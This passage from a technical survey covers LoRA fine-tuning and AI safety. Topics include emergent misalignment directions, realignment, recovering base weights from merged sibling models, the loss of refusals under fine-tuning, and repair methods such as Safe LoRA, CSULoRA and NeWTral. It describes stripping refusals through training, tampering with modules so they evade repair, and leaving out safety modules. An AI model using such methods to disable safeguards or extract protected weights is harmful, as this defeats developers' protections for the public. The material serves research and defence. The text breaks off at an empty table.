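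The researchers also looked for a direction that misaligned models have in common. To find it, they averaged the model's internal vectors at each layer over misaligned answers and subtracted the average over aligned ones. Adding such a direction to the original chat model at a single layer caused up to 50% of its answers to be misaligned.

To remove a direction v of length one from an internal vector h, they replaced h with

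h − (h·v)v

With v = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 1), the dot product is 2, and subtracting 2v from h leaves (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to v. In the nine-module model, removing each layer's own direction cut misaligned answers from 11.25% to 0%. Removing the same direction from all layers cut them to 1%. Removing a direction taken from this model also cut the rate from 20.2% to 4.5% in a model with 336 larger modules trained on sports advice. The two models therefore relied on something similar, despite having different training data and very different modules.

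Part of this structure exists before any harmful training. Nadaf had the original Qwen2.5 14B process identical answers twice, once with an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once as cautious. The resulting differences in its internal vectors had much in common across four topics, including code. Adding these differences to the model's internal vectors made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned, without any training. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found a direction in GPT-4o associated with toxic characters in text (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the tuned models.

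But no single direction covers every case. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, compared directions from models trained on code, medical, financial and sports data. After correcting for the tendency of a model's internal vectors to vary along a few shared directions, they found a cosine of 0.27 between the code and medical directions and at most 0.12 for the other pairs. In a model trained on medical advice, removing its own direction cut misaligned answers from 21% to 10%, but removing the code model's direction didn't help.

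Blocking a direction during training has had mixed results. Nadaf removed the shared directions throughout fine-tuning, and misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, but the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour. When Drake and Eberstadt pushed a model away from its misalignment direction during full fine-tuning on medical advice, misaligned answers rose from 19% to 28%. They suggest that training compensated by moving the weights further the other way.

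### Why the module's own vector looks unrelated

The vector b is nearly orthogonal to the misalignment direction at the same layer, with a cosine of only 0.04, even though the rank-one module causes misalignment by adding b. Two random directions in this model's 5,120-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 0.014, so the overlap is only slightly more than chance would give.

One explanation is that both vectors contain the component that affects the model's behaviour, along with large components that have no effect on it. For example, (1, 5, 0) and (1, 0, 5) have a dot product of 1 and each has a length of √26, so their cosine is 1/26, or about 0.04. If later layers respond only to the first entry, the two vectors have the same effect.

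Turner, Soligo and colleagues tested this by removing the misalignment direction from b. This changed the length of b by less than 0.1%, yet misalignment fell by 30%. Removing the direction from the running sum reduced misalignment by 76% when done at the same layer and by 98% when done at all layers. The small overlap between b and the misalignment direction therefore matters, but most of b's effect comes from something else.

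The other explanation is that later layers turn different vectors into similar ones. When the researchers separately added b and the misalignment direction to the original model, the resulting changes in later layers had a cosine of 0.42. Wang, Engels and colleagues saw a related pattern in other tasks, where retraining a vector from a different random start gave one that pointed in a quite different direction. An auditor who compares a new module's vector with a known misalignment direction could therefore easily miss a harmful module. Comparing the changes that the two cause in later layers is safer, although a cosine of 0.42 still leaves much unexplained.

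### Does low rank encourage broad change?

Training a module with few parameters may strengthen a general tendency more easily than it builds a narrow skill. In *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, Cundy (2025) of the research organization FAR.AI proposed this as the cause of emergent misalignment. On this account, a low-rank module can't add much that is specific to insecure code, so it amplifies an existing character that would write such code. The hypothesis predicts little misalignment at very low ranks, where the module learns almost nothing, and at very high ranks, where it can learn the task itself.

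Cundy trained the 32-billion-weight coding model at 18 ranks from 2 to 512. Misalignment peaked at a rank of about 50, as predicted, while performance on the coding task kept improving with rank. But the misalignment rate was only around 2%, and most of the misaligned answers came from two questions. Some misalignment remained at high ranks, which low rank alone can't explain.

Full fine-tuning is a more direct test because it doesn't restrict rank. Turner, Soligo and colleagues fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5 14B on harmful advice and found that up to 36% of its answers were misaligned. For a Gemma model trained for longer, the figure was 10%. Emergent misalignment therefore doesn't require low rank. But these experiments used advice instead of code, so they left open whether rank matters for code, the original kind of data.

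Drake and Eberstadt compared both methods on both kinds of data, using the general chat version of Qwen2.5 with 32 billion weights. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers.

| Training data | LoRA, rank 32 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 3.4 | 0.3 |
| Harmful medical advice | 25.1 | 22.1 |
| Good medical advice | 0.3 | 1.0 |

LoRA and full fine-tuning gave similar results when the training data was medical advice, but with insecure code only LoRA produced clear misalignment. The code results combine four training runs per method. LoRA had no effect in one of those four, but it did misalign the model in a separate fifth run. The misalignment rate with full fine-tuning stayed at or below 0.75% in all five runs.

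With LoRA, misalignment from insecure code fell as rank rose, from 10.4% at rank one to 7.4% at rank 8, 5.1% at rank 32 and 1.3% at rank 64. This partly supports Cundy's account, but the high rate at rank one contradicts its prediction for very low ranks. At a lower learning rate, the rank-one module learned nothing and caused no misalignment, so the outcome at low rank depends on how strongly the module is trained. Rank-64 modules also fitted the training data better than rank-one modules in every comparison, so it is hard to separate the effect of rank from that of the amount learned. This decline didn't appear in the versions with 7 and 14 billion weights, where misalignment stayed at or below about 2% at every rank.

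Drake and Eberstadt explain the table by how close the training task is to general misalignment. Harmful advice is close, so any method that fits the advice tends to produce general misalignment too. Insecure code is further away, and full fine-tuning has enough freedom to learn the coding habit separately. They haven't measured this distance convincingly, and they tested the contrast only on Qwen2.5 models. For now, it seems that low rank may contribute to misalignment when the harm in the data is hidden, but a higher rank doesn't prevent it when the harm is plain.

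### Why the general solution is easier to learn

A rank-one module can learn the narrow behaviour alone, but ordinary training doesn't find that solution. In a 2025 research update, *Narrow Misalignment Is Hard, Emergent Misalignment Is Easy*, the same team trained models on harmful medical advice with an added penalty:

loss on medical advice + λ × KL divergence on other topics

The KL divergence measures how far the tuned model's probabilities have moved from the original model's, and is zero if they are the same. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. With a strong penalty, a model could give bad medical advice up to 65% of the time while giving no misaligned answers to the general questions. Without the penalty, about 60% of the medical advice was bad and about 40% of the answers to the general questions were misaligned.

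Mixing in good advice on other topics was much less effective. Models still became broadly misaligned when only a sixth of the examples were harmful. With one harmful example for every twelve good ones, general misalignment disappeared, but the model then gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

The researchers then compared narrow and general solutions for a single trained vector, a rank-one module and a rank-32 module. In each case the general solution reached a lower loss on the medical training data and did so with smaller trained numbers. It was also more stable. To test this, they mixed each solution x with a perpendicular noise vector y:

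x′ = √(1 − ε²) x + εy

At ε = 0.6, for example, this is 0.8x + 0.6y. At every noise level, the loss rose more for the narrow solution. When training continued without the penalty, the narrow models became generally misaligned.

A generally misaligned model fits medical examples better than one trained to misbehave only on medical questions, which seems odd. In the discussion of the update, one of the researchers suggested that this is because a narrow model has to recognize medical questions, and rare failures to do so raise the loss sharply. Suppose a general model always gives the expected bad answer a probability of 0.5, for a loss of −log 0.5 = 0.69. A narrow model gives that answer a probability of 0.6 in 95% of cases, but only 0.001 in the other 5%, where it fails to recognize the topic. Its average probability is higher, at 0.57, but so is its average loss, at 0.83. A reader objected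 that language models are very good at recognizing medical questions, and the researchers hadn't yet tested the idea.

Soligo, Turner and colleagues' later conference paper, *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026), adds that the general direction has more influence on text like that used in pretraining. This suggests that pretraining makes general misalignment easy to learn, but doesn't explain why. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried to reach a narrower solution by varying the learning schedule. They found no strong runs that stayed better aligned on general questions while fitting the training data equally well.

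The penalty can also hide misalignment. At moderate values of λ, some models gave no misaligned answers until the researchers scaled up the module. The module had learned the general tendency, but too weakly for it to show in the answers. Testing a module at several strengths could reveal this.

### Training a misaligned model back

Developers who can't detach the module can try realignment, which means training the misaligned model on good answers. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found that 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress misalignment in a GPT-4o model that had been trained on insecure code. In other cases, a few hundred examples worked even when they were unrelated to the original harmful topic.

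In May 2026 Askin and colleagues tested this more systematically on models with 7 to 14 billion weights. They trained each misaligned model on each of twelve sets of aligned answers, one for each combination of three topics and four tasks. Most sets brought misaligned answers close to zero on 240 varied test questions, whichever task had caused the misalignment. A developer may therefore not need to know what the harmful training data was.

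Training a misaligned model to imitate an aligned teacher model's answers, or to match its probabilities, also reduced misalignment almost to the level of the original model. A misaligned teacher passed on only part of its misalignment through harmless-looking data. Askin and colleagues suggest that the models' earlier safety training may make alignment easier to restore than to remove.

Differences in writing style can make realignment look better than it is. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 14B alternately on risky and safe financial advice, using both rank-one and rank-32 modules. At first, 40 safe examples seemed to realign the model, and further training on risky advice no longer misaligned it. But the safe answers in the data were much longer than the risky ones. Once the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid realignment largely disappeared,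 and a second round of training on risky advice misaligned the realigned model again.

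## Removing a module and recovering the original weights

Realignment training can restore a model's good behaviour, but it doesn't restore the original weights. If the harmful module is still a separate file, the developer can get those weights back at once by running the model without it. Recovering them is harder once the module has been merged into the weights, but Horwitz and colleagues showed in 2024 that someone who has never seen the module can sometimes do it almost exactly.

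### Detaching a module

Hugging Face's *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning* describes a single command that switches off every attached module, so the model runs as the base model, and another that deletes a module. LoRA training saves files that contain only the module and the name of its base model, so deleting them can't damage the base. A soft prompt is just as easy to remove, because without it the model receives only the text's own vectors and processes them with the same weights.

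Detaching a LoRA module restores the base model exactly only if the original weights haven't changed, and some LoRA settings change them. According to Hugging Face's LoRA documentation, if a developer also trains the model's bias terms, switching off the module no longer gives the base model's output. Some variants of LoRA change the frozen weights before training starts. PiSSA, for example, moves the strongest singular directions of each matrix out of the base and into the module. If W has rows (3, 0) and (0, 1), a rank-one PiSSA module starts with rows (3, 0) and (0, 0), and the frozen matrix has rows (0, 0) and (0, 1). Detaching the module leaves this frozen matrix instead of W.

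A developer who kept the module's starting values can fix this by subtracting them from the trained ones. If training turned the 3 into 3.5, the difference is an ordinary LoRA module with 0.5 in that position. The developer can add this module to the original W and later remove it to recover W.

A server that detaches a module in the middle of a conversation must also discard the cached keys and values, because the module influenced them.

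Keeping a module detachable makes the model somewhat slower. In a single test in *Scale-QLoRA*, a model with a separate module took 24% longer to generate text than a merged one.

### Subtracting a merged module

In theory, subtracting BA from the merged weights recovers the originals exactly, but rounding can prevent this in practice. Many models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Its values are about 0.0078 apart between 1 and 2, and about 0.0039 apart between 0.5 and 1. Suppose a weight is 1.0 and the module adds 0.003. The sum, 1.003, rounds to 1.0, so the merge leaves the weight unchanged. Subtracting 0.003 then gives 0.997, which rounds to 0.996 rather than the original 1.0.

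The error arises because the spacing between bfloat16 values changes at 1.0. At 1.25 the neighbouring values are equally far away on both sides, so adding or subtracting 0.003 rounds back to 1.25. Errors also occur where the module's change is larger than the weight, since the merged value then falls where bfloat16 values are further apart. For example, a weight of 0.001 that a module raises by 0.01 comes back about 2% too small. If a module's changes are small, subtracting them in bfloat16 therefore restores most weights exactly, but not all.

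Rounding can damage the merge more than its reversal. *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* measured this on a LoRA module for a model with 120 billion weights. The module's median change to a weight was 1.5% of the gap between neighbouring bfloat16 values. A weight must change by at least half that gap to round to a new value, and only 2.6% did. The change that remained after the merge was 34% as large as the one the module had learned, and the cosine similarity between the two was about 0.26. Merging the same module into a release with 8-bit and 4-bit weights preserved 7% of the change and left the 4-bit weights unchanged.

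With a module like this, careless subtraction makes things worse. Suppose someone subtracts the whole module from the merged bfloat16 weights and keeps the result in higher precision. By the law of cosines, the distance from the base, as a fraction of the module's size, is about

√(1 + 0.34² − 2 × 0.34 × 0.26) ≈ 0.97

The merged weights were 0.34 from the base, so the "restored" model is almost three times as far from it as the merged one. Rounding the result back to bfloat16 removes most of this error, and keeping a copy of the original file avoids it entirely.

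Merging a module into a model's weights involves rounding, so safety test results from the unmerged model may not hold for the merged one. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) studied training that stops models from following certain cues in a prompt. Before seeing any results, the researchers decided to accept a merged model only if it gave the same answer as the unmerged one on at least 99% of 3,406 test prompts and its three main scores differed by no more than 0.02. Only 3 of 51 models passed. Merging also weakened the effect of one training method, so models followed the cues more often. The researchers think rounding erased part of the small, spread-out change that this method made to the weights.

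In *Sol-H3* (2026), merging a module into the bfloat16 weights of a video model changed its predictions by 35%, compared with 6% when the merged weights stayed in 32 bits. Running the unmerged module in 32 bits also changed the predictions by 6%, so the 6% probably came from the different arithmetic and not from the merge.

Scale-QLoRA lets a developer restore a 4-bit base model exactly after a merge. The merge doesn't change the 4-bit values, which make up about 90% of the file, so the developer only has to put the original scales back.

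### Recovering a base from its siblings

Suppose a developer publishes several versions of a model, each with a different LoRA module merged in, and keeps the base model and the modules private. Each version of a given weight matrix is then the same original matrix W plus a different low-rank change. If the modules have rank 64, any two versions of the matrix differ by a matrix of rank at most 128, whereas a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix can have rank up to 4,096.

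These small differences can reveal the base weights. The true base must differ from every version by a low-rank change, and as the number of versions grows, other candidates stop meeting this condition. Horwitz and colleagues showed that the merged weights alone can be enough to find the base, without using the modules or any training data, or running the models.

Their main test used Mistral-7B, a seven-billion-weight language model. They trained 15 versions of it on example answers and then continued with preference training, giving each version a different random 80% of the data. The modules had rank 64 and changed the four attention matrices in every layer. The researchers recovered the original weights from eight of the preference-trained versions, with a typical error of about 10⁻¹¹. The trained versions differed from the original by about 10⁻⁵, a million times as much. With versions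 trained only on example answers, recovery took 12 versions and the typical error was about 6 × 10⁻⁹. On 100 test prompts, the recovered models answered very much like the original. The computation takes less than five minutes on a cluster of older gaming cards.

The eight versions were unusually alike because they shared a training recipe and most of their data. But the method also worked on Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, with five modules from a public website. It still worked, though slightly less accurately, with six modules whose ranks ranged from 8 to 100.

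### What recovery requires

Recovering the original weights depends on having several models fine-tuned from the same base with low-rank modules. In tests on an image classifier with a fixed number of fine-tuned models, the typical error grew more than 600-fold when the rank rose from 16 to 32. The rank limit varies by model, and recovery worked at rank 64 in Mistral. Using more fine-tuned models can partly make up for a higher rank, and Horwitz and colleagues expect later methods to need fewer of them.

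The near-perfect figures also depend on how precisely the developer stored the merged weights. In bfloat16, rounding can change a weight of 0.01 by up to 0.00003, far more than the errors in the Mistral test, so the researchers must have worked with more precise merged weights. Rounding is still unreliable protection, because it can leave most weights exactly as they were before the merge. In the 120-billion-weight model above, about 97% of the weights that the module targeted didn't change.

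Horwitz and colleagues did not show how to recover a base from a single merged model. They also left recovery from fully fine-tuned models open and described it as probably the hardest case. Full fine-tuning can change a matrix in every direction, so two fully fine-tuned models need not differ by a low-rank matrix. Recovery has therefore not been shown to work when a developer publishes only one merged version or uses full fine-tuning for safety training, though someone may still find a method that works on the published files.

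LoRA weights can also reveal facts about their training. *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights* (2024) estimated how many images a module for an image generator had been trained on.

### When the base model is already public

The original weights of Mistral-7B and Stable Diffusion 1.5 were already public when Horwitz and colleagues recovered them. The researchers could therefore check their results, but the recovery exposed nothing new. For most modules on public websites, recovery would also expose nothing new, since people can use a separate module only if they have its base model.

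Recovery is a threat when the base is secret and the developer has released several merged versions of it. In 2024 Horwitz and colleagues knew of no developer that had done this with LoRA safety training. They published the finding as a warning because developers were increasingly releasing models in several versions, for example for chat and for code, and using LoRA more often.

Even then, someone who only wants a model to stop refusing harmful requests doesn't need the original weights, because further training can weaken refusals in a single published version. But recovering the weights restores the whole original model, including behaviour nobody would have thought to train back, without needing examples of it. It also reveals the developer's base model, which may be a trade secret.

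### Defences against recovery

Horwitz and colleagues knew of no defence in 2024. Ahn, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *LoREnc*, proposed one for models that run on phones and other devices. It does on purpose what PiSSA does as a side effect. Before release, the developer removes the strongest directions, L, from each base matrix and adds them to the modules of authorized users:

(W − L) + (L + BA) = W + BA

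The stored base is then nearly useless on its own. Removing four directions per matrix raised the perplexity of Llama 3 by 8,793, but the model worked as before with an authorized module. The strongest part of each module stays in a protected area of the device's hardware, so copying the ordinary files isn't enough to get a working model. The method added less than 1% to the computation.

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the method of Horwitz and colleagues failed to recover the original weights from protected files, even with many modules, probably because the files now share only the damaged matrix W − L. Retraining did better. The model's score for matching images to captions fell from 0.267 to 0.118 when the developer removed the directions, and training on 100,000 examples brought it back to 0.231, about three quarters of the way. Ahn and colleagues describe the protection as practical resistance,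 not cryptographic security, and they exclude attacks that steal the key from the hardware.

*Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (2026) tries to make retraining itself harder. An attacker who can see all the weights can reverse simple changes to a model's structure, so the method replaces each MLP with a much deeper network of about the same size. Training has to store intermediate results for every layer, so the added depth increases the memory needed to train the model far more than the resources needed to run it. According to the paper, the lock resisted attackers who knew exactly how it worked. However, it also makes the model harder for honest users to adapt.

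### Who can use an easy exit

A developer whose new module causes harm can detach it in seconds, even if nobody understands what went wrong. Detaching doesn't help if the fault is in the base model, and it also removes any useful skill the module added.

A developer who has both the original and the tuned weights can also try to keep the useful part of the tuning. In *Spectral Unforgetting*, Abro (2026) analysed the difference between the two sets of weights and removed the parts that seemed to cause damage, without retraining. Of the methods tested, this gave the best balance between repairing lost abilities and keeping new ones across 14 combinations of model and task. It also restored safety behaviour that harmless fine-tuning had weakened, without using safety data. LoREnc would prevent anyone but the developer from making such repairs, because even authorized users never receive the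 undamaged base weights.

The same ease of removal is a weakness when the module is what makes the model safe. A gated safety module like the one in *CLEAR*, or a module generated for a particular set of rules, protects the public only while the provider controls the server. If the developer publishes such a module next to an unprotected base model, anyone who downloads both can leave the module out, with no training or technical skill. Merging the safety module before release prevents this, provided that the base stays private and the module's changes aren't lost to rounding in the merge. However, users then can't easily remove the module if it turns out to be faulty.

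A provider that sells access through an API can also put a separate safety module back after a customer has changed the model. *A Generative Approach to LLM Harmfulness Mitigation with Red Flag Tokens* (2025) tested this on a Llama model with three billion weights. The researchers trained a LoRA module that makes the model insert a special warning token when its answer becomes harmful. They then simulated a customer who fine-tunes the model on about 100 harmful examples, and applied the module to the result one or more times. The provider chooses how readily to count a warning, and a stricter setting catches more harmful answers but also flags more harmless ones. The defence works only because the customer never receives the weights, since anyone who had them could run the fine-tuned model without the module.

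## How refusal behaviour is lost and restored in low-rank training

Fine-tuning an open-weight model can damage the refusal training already in its weights, and a developer who has no separate safety module to restore depends on that training. Cheap LoRA training can largely remove refusal behaviour. Most proposed defences and repairs work much better against accidental damage than against deliberate removal.

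### Harmless training can weaken refusals

In *Safe LoRA*, Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024) trained a module for the seven-billion-weight chat version of Llama 2 on Alpaca, a set of about 50,000 harmless everyday instructions and answers. They gave the model harmful requests from 11 categories, and the share of answers without a refusal rose from 3% to 87%. GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 (safest) to 5 (most harmful). The average rating rose only from 1.06 to 2.25, so many of the answers without a refusal must still have been fairly harmless.

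The same data barely affected Llama 3 with eight billion weights. At a suitable learning rate, the share of answers without a refusal rose by about three percentage points. A higher learning rate weakened refusals more but also made the model much less useful.

Other experiments disagree in the same way. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that LoRA training on school mathematics problems substantially weakened refusals in a Gemma model and a Llama model. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a small Llama model's refusal rate rose from 82% to 95% after harmless LoRA training. Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *CSULoRA*, found that the effect varied between datasets and training settings. A developer therefore can't assume that harmless training will either preserve or weaken refusals, and has to test each new module.

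Nobody has settled why fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusal. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) lists two explanations from earlier research: safety training may be brittle, or the original model may resist it. Some harmless examples weaken refusal far more than others.

### Whether LoRA is riskier than full fine-tuning

*Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B lost more of its refusal behaviour with LoRA than with full fine-tuning. Other comparisons found no such difference. Hsu and colleagues trained Llama 2 on purely harmful data and measured harmfulness scores of 4.66 with LoRA and 4.71 with full fine-tuning. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026), Lee, Lee and colleagues found that harmful training with either method reduced Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate from above 90%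 to zero.

The last two comparisons can't show which method is riskier in milder cases, because both methods removed nearly all refusals. The ranking may also depend on the data, as it did for emergent misalignment. For now, there is little evidence that restricting a change to low rank makes it more dangerous. LoRA adds to the risk more clearly by making training affordable for many more people.

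### Safe LoRA

Safe LoRA tries to repair a module after training. It starts from two published versions of a model, usually the chat model and the base model from which the developer made it, and subtracts one from the other at each weight matrix:

V = W_aligned − W_unaligned

Hsu and colleagues treat the output directions of V as a safety subspace. A projection matrix P keeps the part of an update that lies in this subspace and removes the rest:

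P = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

The method compares the module's update ΔW with its projected version PΔW by cosine similarity, treating each matrix as one long list of numbers. If the similarity is below a threshold, PΔW replaces ΔW. Otherwise ΔW stays as it is, which preserves more of the new skill.

For a matrix with two outputs and one input, V and ΔW are columns of two numbers. If V is (2, 0)ᵀ, the projection keeps the first number and sets the second to zero, so an update of (1, 3)ᵀ projects to (1, 0)ᵀ. The cosine between the two is 1/√10, or about 0.32. This is below a threshold of 0.35, so the method replaces the update with its projection. An update of (3, 1)ᵀ has a cosine of about 0.95 with its projection, so the method keeps it unchanged.

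The exact formula requires VᵀV to have an inverse. If V is square, as it is for the query and value matrices that the researchers adapted in Llama 2, meeting this requirement makes P the identity matrix, which changes nothing. Any effect must then come from how the software handles a matrix close to having no inverse.

Safe LoRA normally uses a faster formula instead:

C = VVᵀ / ‖V‖

Here ‖V‖ is the square root of the sum of V's squared entries. C multiplies the part of the update along each output direction of V by the square of that direction's singular value, divided by ‖V‖, so it isn't a true projection. This favours the directions that chat training changed most, but it can also shrink the whole update. V is only a rough guide to safety because it also includes everything else the model learned in chat training, such as how to follow instructions.

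The table shows results for Llama 2, with ordinary LoRA first and Safe LoRA second. Usefulness is ROUGE-1 (a measure of word overlap) for the summaries and a chat score from 1 to 10 for the other two datasets.

| Training data | Harmfulness, 1 to 5 | Answers without a refusal | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples only | 4.66 → 1.06 | 95.8% → 3.0% | 4.5 → 6.3 |
| Summaries with some harmful examples | 2.63 → 1.30 | 45.5% → 8.8% | 50.7 → 49.8 |
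| Alpaca | 2.25 → 1.09 | 86.7% → 6.7% | 5.1 → 5.6 |

In the first row, Safe LoRA projected the update in every adapted layer, which made the model almost the same as the original chat model, so detaching the module would have worked as well. The second row is a better test because the module had learned something useful. The original model scored 34 on summaries, so the repaired module kept nearly all of the gain while losing most of the harmfulness. Only about 11% of the layers needed projecting, compared with about 35% for Llama 3. On Llama 3, a simpler defence, adding a few safe examples to the training data, gave slightly lower harmfulness at about the same summary score.

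Safe LoRA needs no data or further training, but the defender must have the module and the weights of both models. The method suits a company that sells fine-tuning and keeps the result on its own servers, or a developer repairing an honest mistake. But someone who has the weights can skip the repair or retrain the repaired model. Hsu and colleagues warn that attackers who know the method may find ways around it.

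Another option is to protect refusals during training. *SaLoRA* (2025) adds a fixed safety module, computed from harmful prompts and safe responses, while the task module trains. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, the small Llama model's refusal rate after harmless training was 99% with SaLoRA and 95% with ordinary LoRA. But when 5% of the training data was harmful, the two models tested still complied with 84% and 88% of harmful requests with SaLoRA, compared with 94 to 96% with ordinary LoRA. An adversary who controls the training run can also leave the safety module out.

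### CSULoRA's softer correction

Projection removes everything outside the chosen subspace, including parts of the new skill, while CSULoRA only weakens those parts. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues start from the same difference V and keep its strongest directions, enough to account for 95% of its squared size. They consider both the inputs a module responds to and the outputs it changes, which splits the update into four parts: one that matches V's directions on both the input and output sides, two that match on one side only, and one that matches on neither.

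The fully matching part stays unchanged. The method multiplies each other part b by

γ_b = 1 / (1 + E_b / E_ref)

where E_b is the sum of that part's squared entries, and E_ref is the same sum for the fully matching part plus 5% of the total. Suppose the sums are 4 for the fully matching part, 1 for each half-matching part and 14 for the part that doesn't match. Then E_ref is 4 + 0.05 × 20 = 5. The half-matching parts keep 83% of their size, and the non-matching part keeps 26%. No part can shrink below 1/21 of its size, or about 5%. The method then compresses the result back to the module's original rank.

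To test this, the researchers trained two small chat models on instruction-following data in which 5% of the examples were unsafe. The table shows instruction-following accuracy and the share of harmful requests that the model didn't refuse, both in percent.

| Version | Llama 3.2 3B, accuracy | Llama, not refused | Gemma 3 4B, accuracy | Gemma, not refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 73.6 | 2.7 | 76.5 | 2.5 |
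| LoRA | 83.0 | 60.6 | 84.4 | 48.9 |
| Safe LoRA | 80.9 | 62.1 | 85.1 | 4.0 |
| CSULoRA | 79.2 | 1.7 | 85.8 | 1.4 |

CSULoRA restored refusals in both Llama and Gemma, whereas Safe LoRA restored them only in Gemma. On Llama, CSULoRA kept about 60% of the gain in accuracy. The evidence is thin, because it comes from two small models and one random seed, and the test detects refusal phrases without measuring how harmful the other answers are.

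Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues (2026) got a less favourable result in *You Snooze, You Lose* when they tested CSULoRA on modules for eight professional fields. It reduced the success rate of harmful requests only from 54% to 44%. Each team was comparing a rival's method with its own, so neither result settles how well CSULoRA works in general.

Like Safe LoRA, this correction requires the defender to have the module, the chat model and the base model. It is also just as easy to avoid, since anyone with the original module can use it uncorrected, and further harmful training can weaken the corrected version.

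### Translating a module's weights

Arazzi and colleagues consider a developer who downloads a module, for example one for medical questions, but not its training data. The base model has had no chat training, so it has not learned to refuse harmful requests. Whether it refuses them with the module attached depends entirely on the module.

Their method, NeWTral, learns from examples what safety training does to a module. For each base model, the researchers trained modules on datasets from eight fields, once with only the field's own data and once with safety data added. Neural networks then learned to turn the numbers in an unsafe module into those of its safe counterpart. The final system combines a cautious translator with an aggressive one:

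W_new = (1 − g) T_cautious(W) + g T_aggressive(W)

W is one of the module's two thin matrices, and a small network sets g for each matrix from simple statistics such as its variance.

The two translators have to be combined because neither works well enough alone. The cautious one preserves the module's expertise but leaves many harmful answers. The aggressive one produces safer modules, but it lowers accuracy on questions from the module's field by an average of 23 percentage points. It also makes modules for different fields nearly identical. Their updates have an average cosine similarity of 0.91 between fields, compared with 0.09 for modules that had real safety training.

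Across seven base models with 7 to 72 billion weights, the combined system cut the success rate of harmful requests from about 70% to 13%. On harmless questions, its answers were about 88% similar to those of the original modules, and accuracy fell by 3.7 points, compared with 2.8 points for modules trained with safety data from the start.

The paired modules also suggest why a single safety subspace may not be enough. Arazzi and colleagues subtracted each unsafe module from its safe counterpart and compared the resulting differences across fields. Their average cosine similarity was 0.03, so the change that makes a medical module safe is almost unrelated to the change that makes a legal module safe. A larger subspace could cover several fields, but it would have to grow as developers added new ones.

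NeWTral did less well on 14 modules published by other people, where coherent harmful answers fell from 49% to 35%. Twelve modules improved and two got slightly worse. Of the answers to 1,000 misuse prompts, 207 changed from harmful to safe, but 61 changed from safe to harmful.

A user of the method needs only the module and a translator made for the same base model. Making the translator requires many paired modules and safety data. A publisher who has the translator can design a module that stays harmful after translation. In one test, the translated model answered 85% of harmful questions, compared with 2.5% for the same module without the tampering. The tampering left a measurable trace in the weights, but the researchers didn't build a detector for it. Anyone who wants the harmful version can also run the original module without translating it.

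### Where refusal sits and where damage moves

If refusal depended on a few layers, a provider could freeze them while customers trained the rest. In October 2026, Lee and colleagues tested this idea on six chat models from four families.

Researchers removed a model's refusals through harmful training, then ran the original and damaged models on the same text. At one layer, they replaced the damaged model's internal vectors with the original's and let the damaged model's later layers continue. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers numbered from 0, replacing the vectors at layer 12 restored almost no refusals, but replacing them at layer 15 brought the refusal rate back to 77 to 91%. The damage therefore seemed to lie in the first half of the network.

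The researchers then froze layers 0 to 17 and repeated the harmful training. The refusal rate still fell to between 0 and 1%, and the original vectors now restored refusals at layers 27 and 28 instead of layer 15. Freezing also failed to preserve refusals in the other five models and in Llama with full fine-tuning. A defender therefore cannot necessarily protect refusals at the layers where they can be restored.

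Freezing made some answers less harmful. For OLMo 2 13B, the share of answers that a judge model rated unsafe fell from about 90% to between 23% and 63%. Many of the answers not rated unsafe contained no standard refusal but warned that the request was illegal or unethical. For Llama, the unsafe share fell only slightly.

Freezing layers also helped when a small amount of harmful data was accidentally included in an ordinary dataset. With 5% harmful examples, Llama kept a refusal rate of 74 to 92% and still learned its task, while without freezing the rate fell to 10% or less. With 15% harmful examples, even the frozen version refused only 8 to 14% of harmful requests. The defender doesn't need to know which examples are harmful, but must control which layers the training can change, which isn't possible once someone has downloaded the weights.

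Lee and colleagues also tried a repair for defenders who have both the original and the tuned weights. They removed the two strongest singular directions from the change to each matrix, which restored refusal rates of 76 to 100% in four models after short training runs. But longer training on Llama, with modules on more matrices, reduced the repaired refusal rate to 35% of its original level, and training designed to evade the repair reduced the rate to zero. A detector based on the singular values flagged only 3 of 14 failed repairs.

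A projection like the one in Safe LoRA did better, restoring refusal rates of 80 to 96% after ordinary harmful training at its strongest setting. Shrinking the modules to the same size restored only 28 to 78%, so the direction of the correction mattered. Against modules designed to evade repair, shrinking worked just as well as projection, but both methods left each module at no more than 17% of its original size, which is close to detaching it.

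*Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) proposes to restore refusals by taking the direction associated with refusal in the original model's internal vectors and writing it into the tuned model's weights. The defender therefore needs the original model. Such repairs also need testing on harmless prompts. In a related attempt, Lee and colleagues added the refusal direction to a Qwen model's internal vectors. This restored a refusal rate of 98%, but the model also refused 66% of plainly harmless prompts.

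### Safety trained as a separate module

Developers can also put the safety training into a module. In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained chat models on harmful requests paired with safe answers, using either LoRA or full fine-tuning. The table shows how often disguised harmful requests succeeded, followed by scores for chat (out of 10), general knowledge, mathematics and code.

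| Model | Safety training | Attacks that succeed | Chat | Knowledge | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
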